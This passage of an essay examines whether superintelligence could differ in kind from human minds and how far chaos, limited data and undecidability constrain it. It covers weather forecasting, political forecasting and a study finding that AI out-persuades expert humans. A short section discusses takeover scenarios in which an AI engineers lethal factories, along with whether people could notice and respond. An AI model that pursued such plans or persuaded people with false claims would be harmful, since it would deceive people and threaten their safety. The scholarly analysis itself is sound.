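The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had drawn a similar distinction in 1993 between a brain's speed, which affects how soon it finishes a task, and its wiring, which affects what tasks it can do at all. He asked whether a very fast dog would gain any human insight from a thousand years of life, but allowed that a cleverly rewired dog might do better.

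In his 2014 book, Bostrom calls the strong form quality superintelligence and argues for it by pointing to particular talents. People use complex language and make long-term plans, which other animals do little or not at all. Speed doesn't explain this, nor does brain size alone, since elephants have larger brains than people. *Superintelligence 5* notes that he also compares people who have a certain mental ability with those who lack it. Someone who can't recognise faces, for instance, may think as quickly as anyone else. There could be talents that no human has, and a mind with one of them might be as far beyond us as language puts us beyond dogs.

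This makes such talents plausible, but Deutsch could accept nearly all of it, because he puts dogs below his threshold and people above it. The difference between dogs and people is evidence that one threshold exists, but it provides very little evidence about whether there is another.

Bostrom warned in 1998 that the distinction might not be clear-cut, because people could in principle run a superintelligence's program by hand. But he doubted that any amount of education would make us the equals of superintelligences if we were moved to an age of them. A gifted child from ancient Rome, brought up today, could do whatever we can, because she would have about as much raw ability as we do and would need only our knowledge and concepts. He thought it might be least misleading to call superintelligences qualitatively superior, even if the difference held only in practice.

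### Concepts that a mind cannot form

The stronger claim is that we could never grasp some truths, however long we had. The philosopher Colin McGinn called this cognitive closure in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A mind is closed to a property or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey presumably can't form the concept of an electron, though electrons exist. McGinn sees no guarantee that human minds can grasp every true theory.

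He illustrates this with a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume believed human minds do. Such a mind could never think of atoms, because it has never perceived one. It might notice that ice melts and feel that this needs explaining, but it could never find the explanation. Extra time wouldn't help, because every new idea would still be a copy of something it had perceived.

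McGinn borrows a distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who divides questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which systematically elude us. A mystery for people might be a problem for some other species. Chomsky has suggested that the causes of human behaviour may be a mystery. McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, report that he also proposes the self and free will as mysteries.

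The usual argument for closure starts from evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain, and it favours solutions that use few resources and work well enough for survival and reproduction. Our ancestors didn't need to understand the whole universe, so we have no reason to expect that human brains can. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science*, attribute a version of this argument to Steven Pinker, and say that Chomsky considers it a truism that human understanding has biological limits. Wolpert (2022) adds that intelligence requires a great deal of energy. We would therefore expect selection to work against any mental ability whose benefits didn't make up for the energy it used.

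This is a good reason not to assume that we can understand everything, but it is a poor guide to what we can't understand, because people have abilities that their ancestors never needed. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting the Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reasoned that human brains had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and so would never understand curved space-time or quantum physics. Human brains have changed little since then, yet physicists now have accurate theories of both.

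The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a more general argument that doesn't mention evolution. He wrote that any finite thinking system has a built-in structure that restricts what it can think. If he is right, a superintelligence would be restricted too, though the thoughts it couldn't have might be different from ours. But having a structure doesn't by itself rule out any particular thought. A universal machine, for example, has a definite structure and can still run any program, given enough memory.

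### The example of consciousness

McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and considers the two ways people might discover it. They can examine their own experience, which shows them what pain is like but not how it depends on the brain. They can also study the brain from outside, where they find cells and signals that can be explained without ever mentioning experience. McGinn concludes that neither method could ever lead us to the property.

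McGinn also argues from the example of bats, which navigate by echoes. A complete theory of how brains produce consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences. McGinn thinks we couldn't understand that explanation because we can't grasp what those experiences are like. But a person born blind can learn a good deal about how eyes and brains produce colour vision. A theory might likewise explain why a bat has a certain experience without giving its readers that experience, so McGinn's argument needs a stricter idea of understanding than science usually requires.

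The London Review of Books' *Too hard for our kind of mind* summarizes McGinn's view of the problem of consciousness: we are either not smart enough to solve it or "smart in the wrong way". A superintelligence that was smart in the same wrong way would make no progress on the problem either, even if it were a million times faster than us.

Boudry and colleagues object that McGinn confuses having a correct theory with finding it intuitive. A tesseract is the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can prove that it has 16 corners and 32 edges, though probably none of them can picture one. Quantum mechanics predicts experimental results extremely accurately, but the physicist Richard Feynman said nobody understands it. So even if an explanation of consciousness always bewildered us, we might still find it, test it and use it.

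They also think McGinn claims to know too much. To show that people will never explain consciousness, he would need to know what consciousness is, how human minds work and why those minds can't understand it. This is a little unfair, since someone can know that a key doesn't fit a lock without knowing which key would. But McGinn has to rule out every theory people might ever develop, including those that depend on instruments and mathematics nobody has invented yet. He himself notes that John Locke thought people could never have a true science of matter, and that Locke now appears to have been wrong.

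### Whether language and mathematics are narrow

Unlike dogs, people can ask questions such as how the brain produces consciousness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that stating a question that people supposedly can't answer makes it a topic for investigation, and so may start the process that leads to an answer. On this view, language separates us from other animals so completely that we can't infer anything about our own limits from theirs.

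Stating a question doesn't guarantee that we can answer it, as the halting problem shows. In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?*, Wolpert also asks about the questions we can't state. A single-celled paramecium can't conceive of a question. The Santa Fe Institute's account of the essay gives the example of a dog, which probably can't understand that the can holding its food is made from processed rocks. Neither organism would notice that anything was missing, and we might also fail to notice that there are questions we can't conceive of.

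Wolpert describes language as a tool that extends the mind, but he emphasises its limits. Everything people write, including mathematics, consists of finite strings of symbols. He asks whether mathematics seems to describe the world so well only because we can't conceive of the parts it doesn't describe.

Cantor's theorem shows one definite limit on what finite strings can describe. An infinite list can include every finite string of an alphabet, but no list can include every set of whole numbers. In any given language, then, nearly all of those sets have no description of their own. A better language would describe some that ours doesn't, but would still leave out nearly all of them.

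A superintelligence wouldn't escape this limit, because its memory would also be finite, and anything it stored could be written as a finite string. Wolpert does end by suggesting that people might get beyond their limits through contact with alien minds or by building a hypercomputer, a machine that could compute what no Turing machine can. Aliens with finite brains would also be limited to finite strings, though they might have invented better concepts to express with them. A hypercomputer would need physics that nobody has found.

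### Classes of automata

Computer science has examples of machines that differ in kind. In this field a language is a set of strings, and a machine recognises the language if it accepts every string in the set and no others. One language consists of all strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb.

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Suppose we test one with ten states on rows of one to eleven a's. Because there are more rows than states, at least two rows must leave the machine in the same state. Say these are the rows of four and nine. If four b's come next, the machine must either accept both strings or reject both, but only the string with four a's belongs to the language. A machine with more states fails in the same way on longer rows, and running it faster makes no difference.

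If the machine also has a stack, which works like a pile of plates where only the top one is within reach, it can add a plate for each a and remove one for each b. It accepts the string if all the b's come after the a's and the last b removes the last plate. This works for strings of any length.

Languages that need still more memory separate the higher classes:

| Machine | Memory | A language it can recognise | A language it can't recognise |
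|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state machine | its current state | strings with an even number of a's | a's, then equally many b's |
| Machine with a stack | a pile with no height limit | a's, then equally many b's | a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's |
| Linear-bounded machine | a tape in proportion to the length of the input | a's, b's and c's in equal numbers, in that order | programs that stop |
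| Turing machine | an endless tape | programs that stop | programs that run for ever |

(A Turing machine recognises the programs that stop by running them. It never gets an answer about the others, so this doesn't solve the halting problem.)

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, compares people to the simpler machines and a superintelligence to the more powerful ones. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory. He says a machine that could hold a trillion would seem unlimited to us, so people would fail to understand some of its explanations, just as a finite-state machine fails on the harder languages. He concedes that people and superintelligences would be in the same class given infinite time.

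The concession matters because the classes describe machines whose memory can grow without limit. A superintelligence with finite memory is, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine with an enormous number of states, and so are a laptop and a human brain. A machine with a million states could check rows of up to about half a million a's. A person with enough paper to write down a 100-digit number could, given time, count more a's than there are atoms in the observable universe.

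The comparison works better for a brain with no tools. Granger (2020), in *Toward the quantification of cognition*, treats any brain as a finite-state machine connected to a memory store, and asks how the store works. He places other animals no higher than machines with a single stack. He argues that human language needs "nested stacks", which can hold further stacks, but these are still well below a Turing machine in computational power. His claim covers only abilities that all people have and no other animals do. He classes calculus and similar skills separately, because people acquire them through training and outside aids such as pencil and paper.

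People with unlimited time and paper can do any computation that a Turing machine can. Paper doesn't help a dog compute more, because the dog has no rules for using it. People have therefore already made the jump in this hierarchy that seems most relevant, from a brain's own memory to memory they can keep adding to.

### Differences of degree

Even the difference between people and other primates may have begun as a difference of degree. Granger reports that simple equations can predict the size of nearly every part of a primate's brain from the size of the whole. Across humans and the other great apes, these equations account for more than 99% of the variation. The human brain looks like a larger version of an ordinary primate brain, and researchers have so far found no special organ in it that would explain language.

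Someone who doubts that minds differ in kind could take this as support. But it also suggests that enlarging a brain can produce an ability that the smaller brain didn't have in any useful form. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If that increase was enough for language, a further increase might be enough for another new ability. Deutsch would answer that nothing comes after the ability to explain, so the dispute is still about whether there is only one threshold.

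The finite-state machine suggests a test. A difference is one of degree if more time and paper would eventually remove the failure, and otherwise it is one of kind. By this test, people can differ in kind from a superintelligence that runs a program only in what they understand, not in the answers they can reach, because they could run the program by hand. The view that finite computing minds differ in kind therefore depends on understanding being more than producing the right answers. Many people believe that it is more, but that belief is hard to test.

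Examples are also hard to give, because anyone who could explain a concept closed to people would have grasped it. McGinn can describe one indirectly, as "the property of the brain that explains consciousness", but he can't show that we will never understand that property. We would lack clear examples whether or not closed concepts exist, so the lack of them isn't evidence against closure. Monkeys couldn't list the concepts they lack either. If AI systems learned concepts unknown to people, researchers could get better evidence by testing whether people could learn them too.

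Boudry and colleagues suspect that if human understanding has a limit, each advance towards it will take more effort than the last, but none will be impossible. They point out that people can build one comparison on another. Isaac Newton explained how planets stay in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later used the solar system as a model for the atom. Physics students learn a version of Rutherford's model and then replace it with better ones. Experts come to sense when a quantum calculation has gone wrong.

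This process has worked well, but it needn't go on for ever. If each step took longer than the last, a person or a civilisation might never get past a certain point in the time available. A superintelligence that started further on would then know things that people never would, even though nothing in principle prevented people from learning them.

### Whether there is a highest kind of mind

If minds differ in kind and a superintelligence can form concepts that people cannot, it would know truths that we never could. But it might be as limited compared with a still greater kind of mind as we are compared with it. It would be unlikely to notice its limits, for the same reason that we have trouble finding examples of our own.

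A highest kind of mind could exist only if the series of kinds ended, and it would have to grasp everything that every other kind could. That might be impossible even if the series were short, because minds may not fall into a single order from lower to higher. If McGinn is right about bats, they have concepts of experience that people lack, and people have many concepts that bats lack. A mind that could form all of these might exist, but we can't assume that one mind could have every such ability.

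Kinds of mind may be like kinds of computing machine. The table of machines ends with the Turing machine, and adding tapes or stacks to it doesn't let it recognise any new languages. If Turing's thesis is right, no mechanical method can compute anything a Turing machine can't. Only oracles could do that, and if nobody can build one, there may be a highest kind of computing mind. Deutsch thinks people already have minds of that kind.

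But a mind of the highest kind wouldn't have to be perfect, since even a Turing machine can't determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt. A superintelligence might instead keep rebuilding itself into new kinds of mind, gaining new concepts each time. If a program controlled the rebuilding, the same limit would apply to the whole series of minds.

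## Whether useful knowledge runs out a little above human level

A mind that can't know every truth might still know far more useful things than any person does. But useful knowledge might run out just above human level, if people have already mastered some tasks and the rest depend on events nobody can predict. A superintelligence would then have few uses for its extra ability.

### The dispute over headroom

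In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson doubt the common assumption that a superintelligence would do vastly better than people at nearly everything. AI Impacts, which published the essay, compares three games in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). In tic-tac-toe, most children learn how to force a draw, so no mind could play much better than they do. In chess, the best computers have beaten the best people since 1997. In pinball, nobody can predict where the ball will go after more than a few bounces, so a superintelligence could only beat a good player by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the places where it bounces wildly. Heninger and Johnson say skills like pinball have a low ceiling because even the best possible player can't predict the ball very well.

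They accept that many tasks leave plenty of room above humans. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman go further and argue that intelligence matters less in jobs that require longer-term planning. AI Impacts reports that they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If Barak and Edelman are right, an AI might run a company no better than a human chief executive with AI advisers.

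AI Impacts suggests another explanation for the data. If chief executives also need charisma, companies may have to accept somewhat less intelligence to get it. Intelligence still helps with the hard task of finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable business, though each further increase may help less. AI Impacts concludes that the difference between people and a superintelligence may be smaller than many expect, but not close to zero.

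In 2025 two other computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the testable prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

On the other side, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, answers computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's 2014 book. Davis read Bostrom as claiming that a superintelligence would be virtually omnipotent. MIRI replies that Bostrom claims much less and that his argument doesn't need omnipotence, since people have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though they can't do a great many things.

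Davis also pointed out that elephants have larger brains than mice but aren't superintelligent by comparison, and that squirrels are faster than turtles but don't dominate them. MIRI answers that Bostrom describes much larger differences, such as thinking a million times faster. It asks us to imagine sending someone a thousand years into the past with whatever modern knowledge and technology they wanted. That person could become enormously rich and powerful even if they couldn't forecast the weather any better than we can.

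Kaj Sotala reviews research on human experts in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* and finds no sign that extra ability stops helping within the human range. He cites a fifty-year study of more than 5,000 gifted young people. Even among the most able 1% of the population, those in the top quarter earned doctorates more often than those in the bottom quarter (32% against 20%) and more often got tenure at leading American universities (3% against 0.4%). Family background or ambition could explain part of this, and the study has no data on ability above the human range. But human brains are limited by things unrelated to how useful intelligence is, such as the width of the birth canal, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence stopped being useful right at the human limit.

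So even MIRI's view is compatible with some skills having little room for improvement above human level. The dispute is mainly about how many important skills are like this. Chaos theory gives the clearest examples of such limits.

### How chaos uses up precision

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A forecaster who measures the starting state slightly wrongly will therefore be badly wrong after a while, even with the right equations and a perfect computer. The time for which a forecast stays useful is its prediction horizon, *t*:

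*t* = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Here λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, a large improvement in measurement extends the forecast only a little. Suppose a forecaster's initial error is a thousandth of the error they can tolerate. They must reduce it to a millionth to see twice as far ahead, and to a billionth to see three times as far.

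AI Impacts works this out for a simplified pinball table with three round discs. Each has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are 5 centimetres wide. The table is flat and frictionless, so the ball changes direction only when it hits a disc.

Suppose the ball could take either of two parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. The paths meet the first disc at slightly different points on its curved edge, so they bounce off in slightly different directions. The angle between the new paths is at least 2*d* divided by the disc's radius. By the time the ball has crossed the 5-centimetre gap to the next disc, the paths are at least 2 × 5 ÷ 2 = 5 times as far apart as before, and the same thing happens at every bounce.

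If a forecaster knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10<sup>-10</sup> metres, the error grows over 12 bounces by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million. It is then 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a disc, so the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disc.

In the formula, if we count time in bounces, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6. Measuring a million times more precisely adds ln(1,000,000) ÷ 1.6, or about 8.6 bounces:

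| Initial error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| a millimetre | 2 |
| a thousandth of a millimetre | 6 |
| the width of an atom | 12 |
| a millionth of the width of an atom | 20 |

AI Impacts says the last row is impossible, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from positioning the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This seems to be a mistake. The principle limits how precisely we can fix an object's position and speed at the same time, but the effect is far weaker for heavy objects. An 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second could in principle start with an error of about 10<sup>-17</sup> metres, which would allow about 22 bounces. In practice, heat makes the atoms in the ball and the discs vibrate, so the limit probably comes sooner. Even 22 bounces take only a second or two, and extra thought would not add many more.

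The reasoning in this example is school geometry, so a superintelligence would have no advantage in the reasoning and could only make better cameras and smoother discs.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, uses the same formula to argue that no mind running a program can work out its own prediction horizon for every chaotic system. Such a mind would have to check its predictions for all starting states and all later times, which Ganguly connects with the halting problem. The proof is only a sketch, and even a complete proof would apply only to a method that had to work for every system. We have just estimated the horizon for one system in a few lines, and a superintelligence could presumably do this for many others and so know when to stop trusting its forecasts.

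### The weather

The weather is the best-known chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, detailed simulations predict it less well than historical averages for the same place. Scientists often put the limit for any possible forecast at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a report from 1966, which found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. They also list some newer estimates:

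- If forecasters reduced their initial errors tenfold, forecasts outside the tropics could stay useful for about 15 days.
- In detailed simulations that start from almost identical states, the differences stop growing after about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.
- Averages of many forecasts, which cancel out some of the random errors, keep some skill for up to about 23 days.

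The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969 that smaller errors in weather forecasts grow faster, which could limit how far better instruments can extend a forecast. An error about a single gust soon becomes an error about a cloud, which takes longer to become an error about a storm. If a first improvement in measurement gains five days, a second gains two and a half, a third gains one and a quarter, and so on, forecasters will never gain more than ten days in total, however many improvements they make. If the atmosphere is like this, the formula for the horizon is too optimistic, because it assumes that errors always double in the same time, whereas λ increases as the errors shrink. Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this rapid growth of the smallest errors.

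Models trained on about forty years of past weather have recently put these estimates in doubt. Vonich and Hakim used one called GraphCast. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the estimated state of the atmosphere until GraphCast's forecast matched the actual weather as closely as possible. On average, this reduced the error at ten days by 86%. They repeated the adjustment with more precise arithmetic for 61 of the starting times, and those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33.

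Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments also made up for faults in GraphCast. When the researchers gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Tiny changes to the start of a chaotic model have large effects later, so the adjustments may partly have steered the model along the right path without making its starting state more accurate. Vonich and Hakim think the most natural explanation is that large weather patterns are predictable for a month or more, and that small errors affect them only weakly.

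*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of this type don't show the butterfly effect at all, which is a reason for caution. When the researchers made tiny changes to the starting state, the differences grew much more slowly than in physics-based simulations. They also trained models to predict the past, and one was accurate for 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for a similar forecasting model. This should be practically impossible, because winds lose energy to friction and air mixes. Calculating backwards from mixed air is like trying to work out from a cup of milky coffee how someone poured in the milk, and small errors should grow explosively.

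Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leaves out small, fast-changing features. They tested this on a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained only on occasional values of the slow variables forecast them well but missed the butterfly effect. Models trained on complete data correctly reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. The same thing happened with Pangu-Weather. The version that moves forward a day at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves an hour at a time managed only 2.0 days but behaved more like a physics-based simulation. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they also have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors.

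So a forecaster can sometimes do better by ignoring detail, and a superintelligence might be much better than we are at choosing what to ignore. But a model that lacks the butterfly effect can't show that the real atmosphere lacks it. Going by the estimates so far, a superintelligence might forecast the weather two or three times as far ahead as we can, but nobody has found evidence that it could predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year.

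### Acting without predicting

People do many things well without being able to predict everything that affects the outcome, and a superintelligence could use the same methods. The simplest is to avoid chaotic situations. AI Impacts notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They play much better than beginners, although they can't predict the ball's path when it bounces between the discs either.

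Another method is to control the system. A double pendulum, made of two rods hinged end to end, swings chaotically, but shaking its pivot up and down fast enough will hold it upright. Controlling a system requires looking much less far ahead than predicting it does. If a player could nudge the pinball after every bounce, they would need to predict only one bounce at a time, so the error wouldn't build up over twelve bounces. But the player would have to keep watching. AI Impacts says that people can influence the weather by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would mean adjusting what they did every day.

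A third method is to choose a plan that works whatever happens. A farmer with a full reservoir doesn't need to know which weeks will be dry. An engineer can build a bridge to withstand any likely wind without knowing when the wind will blow. Plans like these often depend on statistics, which can be predictable even when single events are not. Heninger and Johnson agree, but point out two exceptions. In some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, and others may settle into one of several very different patterns depending on how they start.

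These methods show that chaos doesn't make intelligence useless. If it did, people couldn't have farmed or gone to the Moon. Anyone arguing that a superintelligence would have little advantage over us would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. That is hard to believe, because scientists keep finding new ones.

But the methods don't make every story about superintelligence plausible. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a long chain of events that ends with factories that can kill everyone. Chaos makes it practically impossible to plan such a chain. Sotala also thinks that no AI could make one plan that covered every possibility. He compares a superintelligence to an expert game player, who can't work out a winning strategy before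 the first move but wins by responding better as the game goes on. Such a superintelligence would need to stay involved, and people who noticed what it was doing might have a chance to respond.

### How much a little data can show

A mind can also run out of information about the present. In his 2008 story "That Alien Message", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a world of people much more intelligent than us. They receive a few frames of video from another universe, with years to think about each one, and work out a great deal about the senders. He claimed that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely one.

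The blogger titotal replied in 2023 that a few frames of an apple give no reason to prefer general relativity to the countless other theories that fit them. Suppose, for example, that the frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and the first shows the apple at the moment of release. It falls 5.4 millimetres by the second frame and another 16.3 by the third. Constant acceleration fits these figures exactly, but so does a rule that the apple falls three times as far in each interval as in the one before. A fourth frame would distinguish between them, because constant acceleration predicts a further fall of 27 millimetres and the other rule predicts 49.

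A fourth frame of the video wouldn't help decide between Isaac Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity. For an apple near the ground, their predictions differ by about one part in a billion. Over the first 22 millimetres of the fall, that difference is less than the width of an atom, while one pixel might cover a millimetre. Even an ideal reasoner that considered every possible theory would have to choose between these two on other grounds, such as simplicity, and would probably choose Newton's.

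Yudkowsky was therefore right that a sufficiently inventive mind could think of general relativity very early, since it could think of almost any theory. But as titotal's objection shows, general relativity would be one of very many candidates, and observing the apple could never show that it was the best. The mind would need other evidence, such as the orbit of Mercury, which Newton's theory gets slightly wrong.

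There is better evidence for the story's more general point, that people leave a lot of information unused. Sotala reports that programs can use people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends do. He also notes that chess players learn more by studying old games than by playing. They try to guess each move a grandmaster made, then check the answer. A superintelligence could study recorded conversations in the same way, trying to predict what each person said next. It could become very good at understanding people before it had spoken to anyone.

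Like Deutsch and Pinker, Sotala thinks an AI would probably need new experiments in subjects such as physics. But a mind that had listed all the simple rules that might describe how an apple falls would know that one more video frame could rule out most of them, and that a thousand more frames would be a waste of time.

### Political forecasts

Political forecasting looks like a skill with a low ceiling. According to Sotala, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent fifteen years studying experts' long-term forecasts and found them no more accurate than those of ordinary newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task was impossible. They asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

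But Tetlock later found people who could forecast political events quite well, at least over months. His Good Judgment Project asked volunteers questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The project used Brier scores, which run from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for confident answers that are always wrong. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. In the first year the best forecasters, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had improved to 0.07. They also did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

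The superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other volunteers were 100 days ahead. If errors in political forecasts grew like errors in pinball, someone whose initial error was a hundredth of what they could tolerate would have to reduce it to a millionth to forecast three times as far ahead. The superforecasters didn't have information that much more precise than the other volunteers had. The other volunteers were probably far from the limit of what could be predicted, and the superforecasters may not have been near it either.

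According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually include only about three causes and six steps. Superforecasters consider more causes, but they often combine them by feel. Sotala suggests that an AI might go further by keeping thousands of causes in one explicit model, finding which part failed when a forecast was wrong, and correcting it. Sotala is extrapolating, and a larger model doesn't help if nobody can measure its inputs. Tetlock's questions were also mostly about the coming year, so the superforecasters' success doesn't show that anyone can forecast politics decades ahead.

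In October 2025, AI systems had not caught up with the best human forecasters. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had an average score of 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101. (This test uses a different scale, on which lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25.) The institute's trend line had AI catching up around the end of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, so they would be wrong only if AI went well past the superforecasters.

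### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's other example was persuasion, and chaos theory is a reason to expect that AI couldn't far surpass people there either. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts says that errors in predicting them typically grow large in less than a second. A simulated copy of someone's brain would therefore soon stop matching the original, so an AI couldn't test thousands of messages on the copy and pick one that was certain to work. AI Impacts thought a superintelligence could plausibly be only slightly better than people at persuasion.

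Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the results with those of participants who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics:

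| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | none | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | a further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
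| AI | written instructions | about 13 |

All the human persuaders except the random members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. The coaching tool showed debaters what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement afterwards was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

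Hackenburg and colleagues then limited how much and how fast the AI could write. It normally wrote 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to about the debaters' length and speed, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's opinions more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

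This is strong evidence that human persuaders are well below the limit of how persuasive it is possible to be, at least in text conversations between strangers. It is not evidence that AI has a method of persuasion that humans lack, because the AI lost its advantage when it lost its speed. In Bostrom's terms, the AI behaved like a speed superintelligence in this one task, not a quality superintelligence.

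In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with participants who had an unrelated conversation, those who talked to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's advantage was large, but giving away some of a £1 bonus is a very mild way of acting against one's own interests, so the experiment hardly tests what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

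The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments replied, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Nobody has tested whether an AI that talked to the same person every week could sustain or increase the effect.

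## Whether undecidable questions arise outside logic

People disagree about whether undecidability affects questions that a scientist or mathematician would ask anyway. The program that defeats a halting checker is built only for that purpose. If every undecidable class were that contrived, undecidability would barely limit a superintelligence. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (Tachikawa, 2022) describes undecidability as a source of unpredictability in physics, besides chaos and quantum chance. Chaos makes a pinball's path hard to predict because small errors in measuring its starting position grow, whereas undecidability would remain even if someone knew the starting position exactly.

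### Single questions and classes of questions

The "problem" in the headline of Nature's *Paradox at the heart of mathematics makes physics problem unanswerable* (2020) is an infinite class of questions, though it is easy to misread as a single one. No single question in that class is undecidable, just as no single halting question is.

If a class of questions about materials is undecidable, any formal system that proves nothing false must fail to prove the right answer for at least one material, for the same reason that it can't settle every halting question. That answer is then independent of the system, though a stronger system might prove it. The argument gives no reason to think that anyone would want to use that material.

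### Equations in whole numbers

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published a list of 23 problems. The tenth was to find a method that determines whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. For example, *x*² + *y*² = 25 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 4, but *x*² + *y*² = 3 has none. Other equations are much harder. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three 17-digit whole numbers, one of them negative, whose cubes add up to 42.

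Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no such method exists. They showed how to write, for any program, an equation that has an integer solution exactly when the program stops.

A simple example shows how an equation can replace a program. Suppose a program searches for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is *n*, and stops only if it finds them. The equation (*x* + 2)(*y* + 2) = *n* has a solution in the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on exactly when this program stops. For programs in general, the unknowns are enormous numbers that together record a whole run, and the equation holds only if each step follows from the one before. Matiyasevich overcame the last obstacle in 1970 by showing how to express powers like 2<sup>*x*</sup>,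 where the exponent is unknown, using ordinary polynomials.

Tachikawa reproduces a single equation, published by James Jones in 1982, that works for every program. Two of its letters stand for the program and the program's input. The equation fits on a page, though one exponent is 5<sup>60</sup>. For certain values of those two letters, it has a solution only if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is inconsistent. Tachikawa says finding those values would be tedious.

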